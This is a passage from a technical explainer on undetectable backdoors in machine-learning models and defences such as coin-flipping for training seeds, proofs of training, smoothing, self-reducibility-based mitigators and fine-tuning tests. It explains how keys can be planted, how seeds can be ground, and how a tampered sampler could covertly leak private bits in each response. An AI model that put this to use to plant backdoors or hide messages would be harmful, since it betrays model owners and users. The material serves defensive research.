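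The mark also exists only if the sampler uses the key, so anyone who has the model's weights can generate unmarked text with an ordinary random number generator. Someone who tampers with the sampler can add a mark without the owner's knowledge. They could leak one bit of private information in each sufficiently unpredictable response by choosing which of two secret keys to use. Zamir later extended the method to hide longer messages. No efficient test of the text would reveal the leak without the keys, so the owner would have to check the sampler's code and the source of its random numbers.

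## Guaranteeing honest randomness, and removing a backdoor without finding it

A client who can't detect planted coins in a finished network can instead control where the coins come from. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) describe three ways to do this. The client can supply the coins as part of the training input, the trainer can prove that they sampled the coins honestly, or several servers, at least one of them honest, can generate the coins with a coin-flipping protocol.

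The simplest option is for the client to supply the coins, but the client must then trust whoever generates them. A bank employee could plant a key in the coins as easily as the trainer could. Proving that the trainer sampled honestly is hard because planted coins can pass every efficient test, so the coins themselves don't show how the trainer produced them. Coin flipping removes the need to trust any one party.

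### A coin flip that neither side controls

The protocol needs a *commitment*, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope. The sender fixes a value without revealing it and can later open the envelope only to that value. A cryptographic hash function can provide this. With four-bit strings, a flip between a trainer and a client works as follows:

1. The trainer picks a random string, say 1011, appends 256 random bits of padding and sends the client the hash of the result.
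2. The client picks a random string, say 0110, and sends it openly.
3. The trainer reveals 1011 and the padding. The client recomputes the hash and checks that it matches.
4. Both sides add the two strings bit by bit modulo 2, which gives the seed 1101.

Without the padding, the client could hash all 16 possible strings and learn the trainer's string early. The trainer can't switch to another string after seeing 0110, because that would require a second input with the same hash. The seed is therefore random if either side chose its string at random. In practice, the strings would have at least 128 bits, and an agreed CSPRNG would expand the seed into all the random bits that training needs.

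The trainer learns the seed first, in step 2, and could refuse to continue if they dislike it. If the client allows three restarts, the trainer can choose among four seeds. Adding more servers doesn't solve this, because if the protocol leaves out missing strings, ten colluding servers that reveal last can choose among up to $2^{10}$ seeds. This is far less control than choosing the coins freely, but the protocol should still treat a refusal as cheating.

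Both sides must also fix the code and data before the flip, because a trainer who knew the seed could write code that turns those bits into planted weights.

### What agreed coins stop

The client still has to check that the trainer used the agreed coins. This is easy if the network keeps a frozen random layer, as in the cosine-feature and random-projection backdoors. The client regenerates the layer from the seed and compares it with the delivered one, which takes a tiny fraction of the computation needed for training. In other networks, training overwrites the initial weights, so the client needs evidence about the whole training run.

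Rerunning the training would provide that evidence but takes as much computation as the original run. Spot checks take less computation but are much weaker. If a trainer tampers with one of 10,000 steps, a client who reruns 100 random steps has a 99% chance of missing it. A cryptographic proof of training is quick to check and covers every step, but producing it takes the trainer extra work. Goldwasser and colleagues wrote in 2022 that this takes considerably more work than honest training, and hoped that the technology would mature.

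The two safeguards stop different attacks:

| Attack | Do agreed coins stop it? | Does a proof of training stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Key planted in a frozen random layer | Yes, if the client regenerates the layer | No, the trainer did run the agreed program |
| Signature check added to the network | No | Yes |
| Spike added to trained weights | No | Yes |
| Poisoned training data | No | Only if the client trusts the data that the proof covers |

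Even together, they assume that the client knows what honest training looks like. Goldwasser and colleagues consider this the more serious limitation. A client who only rents computing power can specify the program, but a client who also pays for expertise lets the trainer choose the program, the architecture and perhaps the data. A proof that the trainer followed their own procedure then does little to show that the procedure is safe.

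### A published seed may be a chosen one

Publishing the raw coins after training doesn't help, because the white-box theorems of 2022 hold even when the auditor sees the coins. Publishing a short seed for a standard generator is much better. In the cosine-feature experiment described earlier, honest weights fit a given key with probability below $10^{-3000}$. There are only about $10^{38}$ 128-bit seeds, so almost certainly none of them produces a planted layer for any possible key. This assumes the generator was agreed in advance, since a trainer could otherwise design one that plants the key.

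A trainer can still try many seeds and publish the one they like best. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues open *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* with the example of a tax office that buys a model for spotting fraudulent returns. In one attack they describe, the model never flags anyone on a secret list. Suppose ten people on such a list are borderline cases, and each has an independent 50% chance of being cleared by a model trained with a random seed. One seed in 1,024 then clears all ten, so the trainer needs about 1,024 training runs to find one. The resulting model has no key or trigger, and a proof of training would confirm that it came from an honest training run.

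Fixing a public source of randomness in advance removes most of this freedom. The trainer publishes the code and a hash of the data, and commits to taking the seed from a future event that nobody controls, such as next month's lottery draw. This gives them one seed instead of a thousand. However, they could announce a thousand slightly different plans and release only the model that suits them best, so the client needs a public record of every plan, including those the trainer abandoned.

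The Alignment Research Center's "train and explain" principle assumes that the seed is drawn at random. A public seed would also meet this assumption, because the trainer couldn't search for a seed on which the explanation fails.

### Averaging the answers around an input

If the client can't control the training, they can change how they use the finished model. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest smoothing it. Let $h$ be a model with outputs between $-1$ and 1. The client replaces its answer with the average over noisy copies of the input,

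$$\tilde h(x)=\mathbb{E}_t[h(x+t)],$$

where $t$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each coordinate. The first half of their theorem holds for every $h$, however malicious:

$$|\tilde h(x)-\tilde h(x')|\le\frac{e\sqrt2}{\sigma}\,\|x-x'\|.$$

The noisy copies of $x$ and $x'$ form two Gaussian clouds. If the two inputs are much closer together than $\sigma$, the clouds overlap almost completely, so $h$ has nearly the same average over both. The published proof omits a cross term, but using the statistical distance between the clouds gives a better constant, about 0.8 instead of 3.8. With this constant, a trigger that moves an input by $\sigma/10$ changes the smoothed output by at most 0.08. The bound is uninformative for a trigger that moves the input by $5\sigma$, because it exceeds the whole range of outputs.

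The second half limits the loss of accuracy. If the true function changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance and the $d$-dimensional inputs are uniform over some region, smoothing raises the average error by at most $2L\sigma\sqrt d$. Goldwasser and colleagues give an example with $L=d^{-3/4}$ and $\sigma=\varepsilon d^{1/4}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the model's original error, so the error at most triples.

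This example gives very little protection at realistic sizes. With $d=10{,}000$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, $\sigma$ is 0.5. Even with the better constant, the change in output is guaranteed to stay below 1/4 only for shifts of up to 0.16. Flipping a single input from $-1$ to $+1$ is a shift of 2, and $d$ would have to be about 270 million to cover it. A client can try a larger $\sigma$ and measure the accuracy, since the first half of the theorem requires no assumptions about the data.

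The running cost depends on the precision. To estimate the average to within 0.01 with 99% confidence, the standard bound requires about 106,000 runs of the model per answer. For a precision of 0.1, about 1,060 are enough. (As with smoothing certificates, the guarantee also fails if the noise isn't really Gaussian, as explained in "Weak, tampered and secretly keyed random number generators".)

The main weakness is that the client has to know roughly how much the trigger changes the input. An attacker who knows $\sigma$ can use larger changes, and Goldwasser and colleagues note that error-correcting codes would let a signature survive the noise. An attacker can also corrupt the model's answers everywhere around one chosen input. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* points out that averaging over that neighbourhood then returns the wrong answer, while overall accuracy hardly changes.

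Smoothing doesn't help against the colliding inputs of the random-projection backdoor either. Adding the key $z$ barely changes the layer's output, so the network gives almost the same answer on $x+z+t$ as on $x+t$ for every noise vector $t$, and the averages over $t$ are almost the same too.

### Asking about random inputs instead

An older technique queries the model on inputs that the attacker can't predict. Suppose the true labels are the parity of some unknown set of input bits, and the model gives the right parity on 95% of inputs. For any string $u$, parity satisfies

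$$h(x)=h(u)\oplus h(x\oplus u).$$

If the defender picks $u$ at random, then $u$ and $x\oplus u$ are each uniformly random, whatever $x$ is. The model therefore answers both correctly with probability at least 90%, even if the attacker has corrupted $x$ and everything near it. With 25 independent choices of $u$, the probability that the majority is wrong is at most about one in six million.

This property, called *random self-reducibility*, lets someone who can solve a problem on most inputs solve it on every input. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues use it to remove backdoors. They define a backdoor very broadly, letting the attacker choose any of the many functions that are accurate enough on the data. A defence is secure if it removes the effect of that choice.

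Formally, a *mitigator* can query the suspect model $\tilde f$ and draw labelled examples from the data distribution $\mathcal D$. For every $\tilde f$ with error of at most $\varepsilon_0$, it must produce a model $g$ such that:

- $g$ has error of at most $\varepsilon_1$, except with negligible probability;
- the distribution of $g$ is nearly the same as a *canonical* distribution that depends on $\mathcal D$ but not on $\tilde f$.

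In the strongest version, "nearly the same" means the statistical distance is negligible. The attacker then has almost no influence on $g$ beyond supplying an accurate model. The defender never decides whether $\tilde f$ had a backdoor, so making the backdoor undetectable doesn't help the attacker. The mitigator must also require fewer resources than training a new model, since otherwise the defender could ignore $\tilde f$ and train one.

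A *global* mitigator outputs a whole new model, while a *local* one outputs an answer only for a given input $x^*$, which the attacker may choose. Both need an assumption about the true labels, which nature determines and the attacker can't change. The defender can check the accuracy of $\tilde f$ on random labelled examples.

### Rebuilding a Boolean function from its largest parts

Every function of $n$ bits, written as $+1$ and $-1$, is a weighted sum of parities. The majority of three bits, for example, is

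$$\tfrac12x_1+\tfrac12x_2+\tfrac12x_3-\tfrac12x_1x_2x_3.$$

A function is *$\tau$-heavy* if every nonzero weight has size at least $\tau$, so this one is 1/2-heavy. If an attacker supplies a model that differs from it on one input in a thousand, each weight changes by at most 0.002. The same four parities therefore still have by far the largest weights, whichever inputs the attacker chose.

The global mitigator uses the Goldreich–Levin algorithm to query $\tilde f$ and find the large parities without checking all $2^n$ parities. It then estimates each weight from fresh labelled examples, without using $\tilde f$. The attacker can't change the list of parities or influence the weight estimates, so the result has the required canonical distribution.

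Functions that examine at most $\log_2 n$ bits, including small decision trees, are $2/n$-heavy. The mitigator handles them in polynomial time. This is an advantage over retraining, since many researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn functions of $\log_2 n$ unknown bits from random examples alone.

But the theorem requires extremely accurate models. The error must be at most $(\tau/12)^2$, and the true labels must be within the same distance of a $\tau$-heavy function. For decision trees of depth 3, the model can make at most one error in 2,304 inputs, and for depth 10, one in 38 million. Even for a single parity, where $\tau=1$, the error can be at most 0.7%. The tax office's model in the paper's opening example is 90% accurate, so the theorem can't apply to it. Better constants might help, but Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that their technique fails once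 the error reaches about $\tau^2$.

### Extrapolating along a line

Suppose the true function is linear and its inputs are real-valued and uniformly distributed on a bounded convex set. Its values at two points on a line through $x^*$ then determine its value at $x^*$. The local mitigator picks a random point $x$ and a second point $x'$ on the ray from $x^*$ through $x$. It queries the model at both points, extrapolates linearly from the two answers to $x^*$, repeats this with new points and takes the median of the results.

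The difficult part is choosing $x'$ so that it is also uniform over the whole set, which keeps the attacker from predicting it. Picking it uniformly along the ray would not achieve this, because volume in high dimensions is concentrated near the surface. In a 100-dimensional ball, a random point lies on average 99% of the way from the centre to the surface.

This geometry also magnifies errors. Suppose $x^*$ is the centre and the two points are 0.98 and 0.99 of the way out. The estimate is then 99 times the answer at the nearer point minus 98 times the answer at the farther one. If each answer is off by 0.01, the estimate may be off by almost 2.

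Polynomials of degree $k$ work the same way, with $k+1$ points on a line and even larger errors. In the following table, $s$ is the security parameter, and the number of queries omits constant factors:

| True labels | Accuracy the model needs on most inputs | Queries per answer | Labelled examples | Accuracy of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear in $n$ variables | $\delta/20n$ | $s$ | None | $\delta$ |
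| Polynomial of degree $k$ | $\delta$ divided by a factor of order $(nk^2)^k$ | $ks$ | None | $\delta$ |

Learning a linear function from scratch takes a number of examples proportional to $n$, so these defences save a lot of labelling when the data is high-dimensional. But for a quadratic function of 100 variables, the model's answers would have to be about 160,000 times as precise as the result, ignoring constants.

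The attacker can still decide where the answer falls within the allowed error $\delta$. The defender can limit this by adding a random offset and rounding to a coarse grid. With a grid spacing of $10\delta$, the attacker's choice shifts the distribution of the rounded answer by a statistical distance of about 0.1, while the error limit rises to $11\delta$. If the labels are linear apart from independent, well-behaved noise, a more elaborate method also removes any systematic bias by comparing the model with labelled examples. With this method, the error grows by a factor of about $n^{0.9}$ instead of $n$, or about 500 instead of 1,000 for $n=1{,}000$.

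### Why the assumptions about the data matter

No mitigator can work for every data distribution and still use far fewer resources than retraining. Feldman proved that queries give a learner almost no advantage if the distribution may be arbitrary, because a learner with enough labelled examples can treat them as the entire distribution and look up the answers to its own queries. Labels without structure cause a similar problem, because a model's answers on some inputs then give no information about the right answers on others.

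Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues therefore assume that the true function is simple and that the inputs follow a known, uniform distribution. As far as anyone knows, neither assumption holds for photographs or text. They call their results preliminary evidence and leave open whether such a defence is possible for broader families of realistic data. Their defence also uses only the model's answers, so one that reads the weights might do better.

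### Remedies that researchers have only tested

The defences above have proofs, though under restrictive assumptions. Fine-tuning, the most common practical remedy, is supported only by test results. It leaves signature checks intact (see "Backdoors locked with a secret key"), and nobody has proved whether it removes keys from random layers.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* tested fine-tuning on its own attack, which adds a sparse spike to the fully connected layers of trained image classifiers. The defender retrained those layers for 20 passes on a few hundred clean images, about 1% of the size of the training set. The last column shows how often the same trigger worked on the reference models, which had no backdoor:

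| Dataset | Network | Trigger success before | After fine-tuning | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional | 99.5% | Over 99% | 0.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 93.5% | 40.3% | 1.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT | 99.6% | Over 99% | 18.8% |
| SVHN | Convolutional | 75.5% | 71.1% | 29.0% |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 80.4% | 3.1% | 0.9% |
| SVHN | ViT | 95.5% | 63.6% | 0.4% |
| GTSRB | Convolutional | 75.0% | 4.9% | 12.4% |
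| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 60.8% | 21.9% | 2.8% |
| GTSRB | ViT | 70.8% | 56.2% | 1.2% |

Fine-tuning almost completely removed the backdoor in two of the nine configurations and had almost no effect in three. These results are averages over ten seeds, and the paper notes that an attacker can easily reject unfavourable seeds before changing the weights. An attacker could also fine-tune each candidate and release the one whose backdoor survives best.

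Accuracy recovered much faster than the backdoor disappeared. After one pass of fine-tuning, the convolutional network on CIFAR-10 rose from 74.1% to 79.1%, close to the original model's 80.2%. This undermines the accuracy check that seemed to expose many of these backdoors, because the attacker can fine-tune the model before releasing it. The proof of undetectability still holds if the reference model is fine-tuned the same way. Fine-tuning on clean data is an efficient procedure that doesn't use the key, so it can't make the two models easier to tell apart.

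Eggen and colleagues tested other defenses against their attack, which strengthens a direction the network already uses to separate two classes. They tried clipping the weights, adding noise to them, fine-pruning (removing units that are inactive on clean data, then retraining the network), and two methods that reconstruct triggers. They report that none of these removed the backdoor without making the model unusable. One likely reason is that suppressing the direction would also stop the network from telling the two classes apart.

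Noise may work better against the random-projection backdoor, whose key depends on almost perfect cancellation. Adding slight noise to the weights, which would let a thief spoil the ownership mark (see "Backdoors in a random projection layer"), would also leave the key only about as good as a collision that known algorithms can find on 8-bit images without the key. The defender wouldn't need to know whether the layer had a key, but nobody appears to have published a test of this remedy.
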